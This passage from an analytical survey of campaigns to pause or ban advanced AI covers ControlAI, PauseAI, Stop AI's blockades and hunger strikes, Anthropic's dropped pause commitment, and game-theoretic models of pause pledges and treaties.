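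In the United States, the proposal closest to ControlAI's goal came from the left. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that both versions were in committee in November. ControlAI has been showing both parties a narrower draft that would ban superintelligence but leave other AI development alone, which Republicans may find easier to support.

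### ControlAI against Open Philanthropy

ControlAI attacks most other work on AI safety, and its main target is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Designing the DIP* argues that a good plan must deal with the whole problem, be public, improve as more people join, and work through democratic institutions. ControlAI thinks Open Philanthropy's plan is undemocratic. It says the funder expects superintelligence soon and tries to make sure that "responsible" people build it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant, and in exchange its leader, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky later helped with the founding of Anthropic, whose president is his wife, and has since joined the company. Open Philanthropy also spent more than $80 million on CSET, a think tank that placed fellows in the Biden administration. ControlAI complains that, meanwhile, nobody told the public about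 the danger or asked what people wanted.

Some of this criticism is exaggerated. Funding advisers for elected officials is ordinary lobbying, and the officials still answer to voters. ControlAI also holds its briefings in private, although it asks for a public commitment afterwards. The criticism of Open Philanthropy's bet on careful companies is more serious, because that bet succeeds only if such a company will hold back when doing so is against its interests.

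The organisation METR tests models for dangerous abilities, but ControlAI makes the related complaint that nothing obliges a company to stop if METR finds one.

### Famous names and the case for a treaty

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It is far shorter than the institute's 2023 letter and has no six-month limit. The signers want a prohibition on building superintelligence to last at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

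The institute wanted signers who agreed on little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the 2023 letter. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed as well. According to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, 108,738 people had signed by November, more than three times as many as signed the 2023 letter.

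No company stopped work in response to the statement. A list of signatories like this is more useful to a politician who already partly agrees but doesn't want to be alone in saying so. In February 2026 the Labour peer Philip Hunt opened *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* by citing the coalition behind the statement, then argued that Britain should lead the way to a moratorium. He could point to laureates and faith leaders rather than rely on his own authority.

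The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has gone further and drafted a treaty. Its researchers reason that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere, so one country gains little safety by stopping while others carry on. They admit that under an agreement the world would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead, and industry and investors would lose money. They also accept that inspections could leak secrets and that some risk of authoritarian rule would remain, but they think a race would be worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer, once favoured keeping such plans among insiders but now stresses public awareness.

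Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed ControlAI's statement, argues from national interest that no state can want anyone to build a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty (Browne 2026). This is persuasive if governments believe that nobody could control superintelligence, but a government that expects to build it first and control it has a reason to refuse limits. Trump has dismissed international guardrails altogether.

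### A pause triggered by test results

A company can also promise in advance to stop. Anthropic published the first *responsible scaling policy* in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted frameworks of their own. Anthropic borrowed its numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It named abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and promised to test for them at intervals during training. If a model showed such an ability before Anthropic had matching protections against theft and misuse, the company had to stop scaling up until those protections were ready.

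Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, defended the idea that October in a post, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He agreed with campaigners that companies should pause before building something catastrophic. But he argued that a call to pause now leaves open the conditions for resuming work, while a scaling policy sets them in advance. He also thought companies were more likely to accept a limit that applies only if a test goes badly than to stop immediately, and that once several had accepted such a limit, a government could turn it into law instead of inventing a rule.

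The argument depends on tests catching a dangerous ability before it does harm, and on the company then keeping its word. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the third level, so it applied the extra protections and carried on. The policy worked as designed, but the episode did not show whether Anthropic would stop if the policy required it.

### Anthropic drops the promise

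In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It said the thresholds had proved blurrier than expected, because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. It also said that governments had not followed with rules, and that no company could meet some of the security requirements for the highest levels alone. Its main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping the company's model training would not have helped anyone.

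Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It also said it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics answer that competition was foreseeable, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and that a promise to stop is worth having only if it holds when stopping is expensive. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft, welcomed the risk reports but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that prompts a warning. The organisers of a November 2026 statement against Anthropic also cited the change. Sanders's office makes the same complaint about the whole industry. It notes in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill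 to Ban Superintelligent AI* that big AI companies have said they would pause if their systems outran their safeguards, and that none has taken "meaningful steps to back up these words".

Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is hard to fault, and PauseAI describes the race in much the same way. But it removes much of the appeal of Hubinger's proposal. Companies could easily accept a conditional limit because it didn't constrain them at the time, and for the same reason they could drop it before it ever did. Hubinger had hoped that governments would make the promises binding, but they hadn't by February 2026, so ControlAI's complaint about testing without enforcement looks right.

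The companies have since asked for restraint that applies to everyone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed, though Hunt saw no sign that companies could or would arrange one. In the autumn Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. OpenAI now backs global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", as quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

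Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that moving more slowly towards superintelligence does nothing about the danger of reaching it. That goes too far, since extra time might let somebody solve the alignment problem. But Miotti is right that slowing down offers no protection if nobody solves it.

### Does protest make the cause look fringe?

Many people who work through institutions would prefer that campaigners didn't protest. They argue that people tend to be wary of an organised crowd shouting about something unfamiliar, and that a placard has no room to explain that Nobel laureates share the worry. An AI company could easily encourage the press to associate the protesters with vandals, or even with the Unabomber, who killed people in the name of opposing technology. An official who privately fears superintelligence would then risk more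 by admitting it, and a lobbyist would have to begin each meeting by distancing herself from the protesters. Some critics object only to the timing. They think small protests grow into large ones when the public already shares the concern, so persuasion should come first.

Protesters reply that officials stay quiet because the subject sounds odd, and that each news report of a march makes it sound less odd. One British volunteer said that politicians ask lobbyists, "if this is important, where are the protests?", but admitted that this might not be their real reason for doing nothing. Leafleters also report that the public is easier to approach than critics imagine. One experienced leafleter estimated that between a quarter and a half of the people who stop to talk are open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and said that the people who are coldest at first are those who think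 the leaflet is promoting AI.

Neither side has much evidence. When a sceptic asked for polls or studies, a protest organiser answered that no good dataset existed and that she was confident in her own understanding of social change. ControlAI's sign-ups seem to have slowed in 2026 as the marches grew, but they might have slowed anyway, because any such campaign signs up its easiest recruits first.

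The fear of looking fringe held up poorly in one case. According to ControlAI, critics on LessWrong, the main internet forum for discussing extinction from AI, predicted that the 2023 open letter would cause a public backlash and said that speaking plainly might make things worse. Three years later a prime minister was discussing the loss of human control with a parliamentary committee. But an open letter from professors is much more respectable than a blockade, so this case is weak evidence about the tactics that worry lobbyists most.

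There is also some evidence that briefings alone won't be enough. Of the eight campaigns that lgonza studied, the clearest success in passing a law was the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and 412 MPs signed a motion. Britain passed the Climate Change Act within three and a half years. But the campaign had far more staff than ControlAI, and most voters had already heard of climate change. It applied pressure largely through letters, so its success is better evidence for organising voters than for marching.

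ControlAI has had less success with emails so far. Its British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000, which by its own estimate produced only five to ten signatures. It has nevertheless begun to organise its supporters, inviting people who are worried about superintelligence to join local "Citizens Chapters".

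## The case for nonviolent law-breaking

PauseAI and ControlAI want voters, ministers or the signatories of a treaty to stop the AI companies. Other campaigners would rather obstruct the companies directly, even if the police arrest them. They argue that an emergency calls for emergency measures, that disruption wins attention that marches don't, and that people take a warning more seriously when the person giving it has something to lose. For the same reasons, some have gone on hunger strike or interrupted industry events.

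### The break with PauseAI

Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI. According to Morgan (2026), they bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow, and this led to the founding of Stop AI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they were pushing for protests that would break the law. Morgan does not mention an expulsion, but in both accounts the split was over illegal protest.

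Reichstadter had protested over other causes before. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the office of Miami-Dade County's mayor over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, he left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign against AI. Another blockader, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

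Stop AI's written plan draws on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on how often peaceful movements bring down governments. The group takes this to mean that such movements nearly always succeed once 3.5% of the population is actively protesting. Stop AI hopes to reach that share in the United States, about 12 million people, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments. The plan also repeats the claim that a small group could stop AI development just by blocking entrances again and again. This is a separate strategy, because the small group would have to stop development by itself rather than use blockades to publicize a movement that needs 12 million people. Stop AI's actions so far make sense only as publicity for that larger movement.

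### Acting as if the emergency is real

Kaufmyn believes there is a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asks people what they would do if they believed it too. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* quotes Reichstadter making a similar appeal: "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real." People judge a danger partly by how others react to it. If someone says that everyone may die and then carries on as normal, onlookers can reasonably conclude that she doesn't mean it. Pho describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures, and the law-breakers want to close that gap.

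Stop AI also argues for acting as though smarter-than-human AI will arrive within five years. The group thinks it will have lost nothing if that prediction is wrong, but that wrongly assuming AI will take longer would be fatal. On this view, criminal records don't matter if everyone is dead. The group concedes that peaceful civil disobedience may not work, but thinks it is worth trying.

This argument shows that people should be willing to make large sacrifices, but not that they should make them for a blockade. It assumes that a failed protest harms only the protesters, whereas Maxime Fournes of PauseAI thinks it harms the whole movement. In a newspaper report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, he predicts that such direct action will set off "an immune response" in wider society and let AI companies dismiss their opponents as criminals. If Fournes is right, a blockade makes a pause less likely,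 and a shorter deadline makes the damage worse because there is less time to repair it.

Careless warnings of an emergency also damage a campaign's credibility. The press release for Stop AI's first blockade said that some experts thought AGI could arrive that year, and put the chance that AGI would cause extinction above 99%. The organiser who annotated the release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* thought "AGI in a year" made no sense, but defended the 99% as a long-term figure. A commenter replied that even among people worried about AI, only a fringe would accept that number, and that it made the group easy to dismiss as cranks. The organiser broadly agreed with the criticism of the release.

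### Roger Hallam and the unpopular protest

Roger Hallam, a cofounder of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, gives a well-known answer in the series *Designing the Revolution* to people who say that disruption puts the public off. If a driver stuck behind a roadblock says she supports the cause but can't stand the methods, Hallam would count that as a success, because he thinks her support for the cause is all that matters, even if she dislikes the protesters.

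But she may have approved of the cause before she met the roadblock, and she may approve of it less now. Some experiments have found that extreme tactics lower support. Hallam's defenders reply that a tactic can reduce people's liking for a movement, their agreement with its cause or their willingness to join it without affecting the other two.

The argument fits AI less well than it fits climate change. The driver already knew what climate change was, but many people have never thought about extinction from AI. If they first hear of it from somebody chaining a door shut, they have no existing agreement with the cause that could survive their dislike of the protester. But an unfamiliar cause also has the most to gain from any kind of attention.

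The protesters often have a narrower aim than Hallam's. Stop AI's organiser doubted that most Americans felt strongly about AGI, whatever the polls showed, and wanted the blockades to show people who were already worried that they could act. Reichstadter told Morgan that he was trying to find enough people willing to push back, not to reach everybody. A tactic can achieve that even if most of the public dislikes it, as long as the dislike doesn't turn into hostility to the cause.

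### The blockades at OpenAI

Stop AI repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors between October 2024 and February 2025. The organisers planned to return after each arrest until a judge jailed them pending trial. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. They thought that if a jury accepted this defence, they might be free to keep blocking entrances.

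On 22 February 2025, Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the protesters would lock OpenAI's doors. Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles, and several people sat down in front. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* says officers offered to let the protest continue if everyone moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and police cut the chain. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests.

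The blockade kept almost nobody from working because the offices were closed that Saturday. Even on a weekday, locking an office door would not interrupt a model training in a data centre elsewhere. The protesters could have made the same speeches to the same cameras from the pavement, but staying in the doorway got them arrested, which gave them a trial at which they hoped to question Sam Altman about extinction.

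That part of the plan made national news in November 2025, when an investigator for the defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Altman with a subpoena during a public conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Reichstadter credited the blockades with making the stunt possible. But the group did not win the freedom to keep blocking doors. Police arrested Reichstadter again on 4 December for returning to OpenAI against a court order, and a jury later convicted Kaufmyn.

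Stop AI was meanwhile changing its message. Its early banners read "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, whom members elected as leader in autumn 2025, moved the group away from talking only about extinction because he thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner objected, and left that November amid accusations of assault and threats.

### Four hunger strikes

| Striker | Place and start | Demand | End |
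|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco, 1 September 2025 | Stop endangering lives; use the company's resources to negotiate an end to the race; explain what right it has to risk other people's lives | After 30 days |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London, 5 September 2025 | A public promise to halt frontier development if the other major companies agree to | After about a week |
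| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London, early September 2025 | Joined Trazzi's protest | Before Reichstadter's |
| Elliot Callender | Anthropic, San Francisco, 23 November 2026 | Stop recursive self-improvement, among others | Still fasting on 2 December 2026 |

Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he would keep fasting until Amodei met him, which Amodei never did. Trazzi stopped after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* judges that Reichstadter's fast failed because Anthropic did not pause development, which is true but sets a very high bar for one man's protest. *Business Insider*, *The Verge* and others covered the hunger strikes. PauseAI had held a London protest that summer with a few dozen people, so a fast can evidently bring a lot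 of coverage per participant.

Trazzi's demand had the best chance. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked only for a statement from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. He thought a statement would be enough, telling Thubron (2025) in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* that if enough leaders publicly promised to stop once the others did, there would be a coordinated pause. Four months later, Hassabis offered to advocate a pause, but there is no sign that the fast prompted his offer. It was also weaker than what Trazzi wanted, since it depended on other countries as well and committed DeepMind to nothing. Trazzi then turned to a lawful method, and in March 2026 he helped organise the Stop the AI Race march, where nearly 200 people asked Amodei for a public commitment to pause.

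Callender wants much more. According to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, the demands include that Anthropic stop training AI altogether, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a message headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender listed eight conditions and would end the strike if any one of them were met. A second person joined on the second day, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates.

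### Pull the Plug interrupts the industry

Pull the Plug had about 300 members in October 2026, most aged between 20 and 40. A month earlier, one of them had climbed on a chair at a packed AI conference in London, with speakers from OpenAI and Amazon, and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were at best incompetent. A video of the speech drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the *Washington Post* reported on it. Four people took part in the protest at the Nvidia dinner in October. Two unfurled the banner and shouted until staff or guests wrestled them out of the door, while Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, filmed.

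Emma had never taken direct action before. She wanted to show other people that they need not feel powerless, which is close to what Stop AI's organiser wanted from the blockades. But she joined because the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation had alarmed her, and she would probably have found some campaign even without the speech on the chair. The likes are weak evidence too, since a like takes even less effort than signing up.

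The group's tactics have not cut it off from lawful campaigners. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the group organised the February 2026 march in London with PauseAI. Pull the Plug's later interruptions have strained that cooperation further, since Fournes objects to that style of protest.

### Anthropic's flotation, and Reichstadter's return

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, two groups protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Ban RSI first held a lawful rally. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, described a swarm of AIs running experiments and training new AIs. At noon, Stop AI followed with a sit-in in front of the doors. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that police arrested four people at the building owner's request,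 took them to a station and gave them citations.

KTVU's report gave the lawful rally at least as much coverage as the blockade, and Kokotajlo was the one who explained recursive self-improvement to viewers. The arrests did not get the argument more airtime. This is only one broadcaster's report, but it is a rare case of both methods being used at the same place on the same day.

In New York, about 30 people demonstrated outside Nasdaq's headquarters in Times Square, and police detained several of them, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. The protesters carried flags calling for an end to war, "tech oligarchs" and the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Apart from their target, they had little in common with the San Francisco groups.

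Reichstadter's presence at the San Francisco blockade seems odd at first, because Stop AI had said in April that it removed him and Kirchner in 2025. Morgan says Reichstadter left in August of that year amid internal disputes and has acted independently since. If so, he was acting on his own during the 30-day fast and when he was arrested in December, although KQED still described him as a member that month. Yet in November 2026 he spoke through a megaphone at Stop AI's protest.

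He told KTVU that he was a cofounder, which is true whether or not he still belongs, and KTVU did not report that the group had taken him back. Most likely, he remains outside the organisation but is welcome at its protests. PauseAI can at least withdraw its name from a chapter that breaks the rules. Stop AI can remove a cofounder from its leadership, but it can't easily stop him from protesting on the pavement, and reporters will go on identifying him with the group.

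### Is a hunger strike coercion?

A hunger strike can look like blackmail, since the striker threatens to starve unless a demand is met. Callender came close to putting it that way in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, saying it would be "bad press" for the company if the fast had to last more than 40 days. Reichstadter spoke more of conscience. He told Sheremet the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if ten righteous people could be found there, and said he was looking for ten people of integrity at Anthropic.

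Bad press alone is not coercion. Newspapers and boycotts threaten companies with it all the time, and Anthropic could clearly withstand it. The company ignored Reichstadter for 30 days and about fourteen months later raised some $81 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. The charge of coercion is stronger when the threat is a death. If companies or governments gave in to that, the person most willing to die would decide policy, and people who wanted to speed up AI could go on hunger strike too.

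That is a good reason not to give in to hunger strikes, but the strikers have mostly not made the threat. Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to, and Callender has set health limits in advance. A fast with such limits is closer to a very uncomfortable vigil than to an ultimatum. It also gives the company less reason to act, because the company can wait for the fast to end.

The harm to the strikers is a more serious worry. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the fast would mostly impress people who already agreed, while encouraging others to hurt themselves for the same attention. Another thought that effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good, were too quick to call such protests useless. The first commenter was right that others would follow. Trazzi said he was acting in support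 of Reichstadter, Sheremet joined Trazzi, and a 71-year-old woman who visited Reichstadter's protest said she might fast as well. Each striker is therefore partly responsible for the health of the next, even if the strikers would call this solidarity.

### Disrupting people who already agree

Some protests have also interrupted events with friendly audiences, including an effective altruism conference and a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the 2023 letter. Effective altruists provide much of the money and many of the researchers for AI safety work. Critics say these interruptions drive away allies the campaigns can't easily replace.

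Hallam's argument works against the protesters here. He is willing to have people dislike the method because they may also learn about the cause. An audience that came to hear Bengio already knows about the cause, so interrupting him only creates dislike. Interrupting a dinner for Nvidia doesn't have this problem, since few of the guests were going to help anyway.

The protesters reply that the people most worth shaming into action are those who believe in the danger but do little about it, or who help the companies. Shame might work on some individuals, and at least one well-known insider has turned up at a blockade. She is Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers and is quoted in KTVU's report on Stop AI's November protest. But shame does not seem to have brought her there. Nine days earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) had given her own reasons,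 including that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, and that involving the public is not very dangerous.

Critics also object to how few people make the decision. If ninety-five of a hundred worried people conclude that disrupting a talk would backfire, the other five can still do it, and everyone shares the consequences. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and the usual advice is to give weight to how many others held back. The protesters could fairly answer that AI companies ignore the same advice when they race each other, but that is a reason to confront the companies rather than to interrupt Bengio.

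## What to demand: a conditional pause, a treaty or a permanent ban

The campaigns all want somebody to stop building stronger AI, but they disagree about who should act, what should stop and what would let the work resume.

| Campaign | Who must act | What stops | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race | The heads of all major AI companies, by public pledge | New frontier models, once every other major lab credibly stops too | The pledge does not say |
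| PauseAI | Governments, by binding treaty | Training of the most capable general systems | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Ban RSI | Governments, and AI companies acting together | AI systems building their own successors | Open-ended |
| Freeze AI Now | AI companies and the US Congress | "Rapid" AI development | Apparently, new regulation |
| Stop AI | Governments everywhere | All work towards AGI | Nothing |

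Stop AI makes the most sweeping demand. In one statement, it calls on governments to shut down every project working towards AGI, including OpenAI. It cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence, though many of those people might object to closing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

PauseAI wants a treaty with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. Da Rui and Fournes agree with the companies that pausing unilaterally is "no long-term answer". At the London march of February 2026, PauseAI's British branch also asked company chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules, according to a press release (PauseAI, 2026).

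Freeze AI Now makes the vaguest demand. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October 2026 so that the public, not "big tech CEOs", would decide AI's future. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes the demand as a freeze on rapid development, along with more thoughtful regulation by Congress. This doesn't specify how much development must slow, which probably helped a broad coalition agree on it.

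Ban RSI objects to a method of building AI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who spoke at Ban RSI's rally outside Anthropic on 19 November, wants the company to lobby governments and work with its rivals for a complete ban. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the project's own research to dispute the premise that self-improving software would become all-powerful.

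Even people who fear AI building its own successors would find it hard to define what to ban. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, while people still chose the problems and judged the results. A ban covering that arrangement would prohibit what Anthropic was already doing. If the ban covered only AI working with nobody in charge, a company could comply by keeping somebody nominally in charge. Anthropic accepts in its share prospectus that letting AI design its successors unsupervised would be unsafe, so it could probably sign a loosely worded ban without changing how it works.

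### Trazzi's pledge

Stop the AI Race has one demand, which Michaël Trazzi first made during his 2025 hunger strike. It wants the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". On 21 March 2026, the month after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and xAI, more than the 140 or so that Trazzi had expected (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, 2026). Futurism reported the march as a call for a complete stop, but exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) noted that the organisers wanted neither an immediate nor an indefinite halt.

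The second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express (2026) put the crowd at about 400, Hindustan Times' headline was *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, and Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) put turnout in the "low hundreds". Trazzi now explicitly included China in the condition. During a pause, people could go on using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower tools and to alignment. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the march because companies could conceivably meet its demand, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

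The group got its best answer from a chief executive in January, before either march, when a Bloomberg journalist raised the idea of a collective pause and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind replied "I think so". In June, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same and the systems to check this existed. Trazzi objects that expecting to pause is not a commitment. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026), Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the idea "cost-free" rhetoric about an option Anthropic doesn't plan to take.

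Marcus's complaint also applies to the pledge Trazzi wants. A chief executive could sign it, wait, and later say that some rival had not "credibly" stopped. Anthropic says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Trazzi's one-sentence pledge specifies only a rough trigger. It is short enough to make a good slogan, but a company that meant it would have to say what evidence would convince it that its rivals had stopped.

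In September the group turned to the city government. Amodei and Altman had asked for government help in slowing down, but Washington had not answered, so Trazzi called a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen protesters. The marchers also wanted a global treaty, according to Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*. But a city-wide pause would have restrained OpenAI and Anthropic while DeepMind in London and the Chinese labs carried on, which the original pledge was designed to avoid.

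### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers illustrates why the form of a demand matters. Two developers each choose to pause or race, and *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be for either of them.

- If both pause, each gets 2.
- If one races alone, it gets 4 − 0.10*C*, and the one that paused gets −0.10*C*.
- If both race, each gets 1 − 0.12*C*.

So a lone racer creates a 10% risk of a catastrophe that hits both developers, and a second racer raises the risk to 12%.

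| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.2 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2.6 | Do what the other does |
| 60 | 2 | −2 | −6 | −6.2 | Pause, whatever the other does |

At *C* = 10 the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each gains by racing while the other pauses, so neither would keep a pledge to pause. They would keep to a treaty that fined a developer more than 1 for racing alone.

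At *C* = 30, each developer prefers to pause if it believes the other has paused, and to race if the other is racing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and a conditional pledge can move the developers from racing to pausing. With these numbers, pausing is the better bet for a developer that thinks the other is more than about 29% likely to pause.

At *C* = 60 nobody needs a pledge, because each developer should stop even if the other doesn't. The best choice changes at *C* = 20 and again at *C* = 50.

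If a second racer adds two points of risk, people who fear extinction would have reason to demand an immediate halt by each company, as Guido Reichstadter did of Anthropic, since they would presumably put *C* far above 50. But Anthropic dropped its promise because it thought that stopping alone would not make the world safer. If the risk is 10% whether one developer races or two, racing alongside a racer has a payoff 1 higher than pausing, however large *C* is. A joint pause is still stable above *C* = 20. Trazzi is therefore asking a company to pledge no more than its stated beliefs imply, while Reichstadter has to persuade it that those beliefs are wrong. *You should come to the AI protest* (2026) used this point to recruit company employees for the July march, telling them that their employers had accepted the idea in principle but "stopped short of committing".

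The game also shows how a pledge could fail. A developer that privately thinks *C* is 10 would sign and then race. With more than two developers, a single refusal releases all the others from the pledge.

### When a moratorium would suit a state

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a similar argument about states. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Critics usually say that a moratorium is against each country's self-interest, because whoever stops loses to whoever continues. In the paper's model, state *i* expects a payoff of

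$$EU_i = P(i\text{ wins})\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] + P(i\text{ loses})\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C]$$

Here *s* is the chance that the winning state avoids catastrophe, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. *C* is again the cost of catastrophe, but now measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. Racing and starting ahead each improve a state's odds of winning. σ is uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. The higher it is, the less the outcome depends on who is ahead.

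Suppose two states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The formulas then give two thresholds for the ratio of how bad catastrophe is to how good victory is. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each wants to do what the other does. A ratio above 8.9 is enough that even a selfish state should pause, whatever the other does.

A state that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". A pause is easier to sustain when winning the race brings a smaller advantage.

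The thresholds look low mostly because Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk. They base this figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, but choosing 15% was a judgement. A government that expected the same gain in speed at only a 1% risk would not join even a mutual pause unless *C* reached about 38. So politicians who think the danger is remote can rationally refuse a moratorium, and campaigners would have to change those politicians' estimate of the risk.

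In the model, a pause by both states still ends with one of them winning the race safely. The model therefore supports a temporary halt followed by careful development, but not Stop AI's permanent ban, under which no one could win.

Roussel and colleagues also admit that their model simplifies by assuming each state decides once, acts as a single decision-maker and has only one rival. They expect that more rivals would make a moratorium harder. They argue that the perceived cost is rising anyway, citing the 2023 open letter, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. The summit and institutes show that governments are worried enough to hold meetings and pay for research, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race.

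### How a pause would end

A state deciding whether to sign a treaty will want to know how it can leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly describe how a single country may leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, though many other members do not recognise its withdrawal.

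Finke imagines NATO members and China agreeing to cap the computing power used to train a model, then grades possible rules for raising the cap. Three of these rules roughly match what campaigners have asked for.

| Rule for lifting the limit | Closest demand | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety and preparedness | PauseAI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
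| A fixed date | The six-month letter of 2023 | Low | High | Medium | High |
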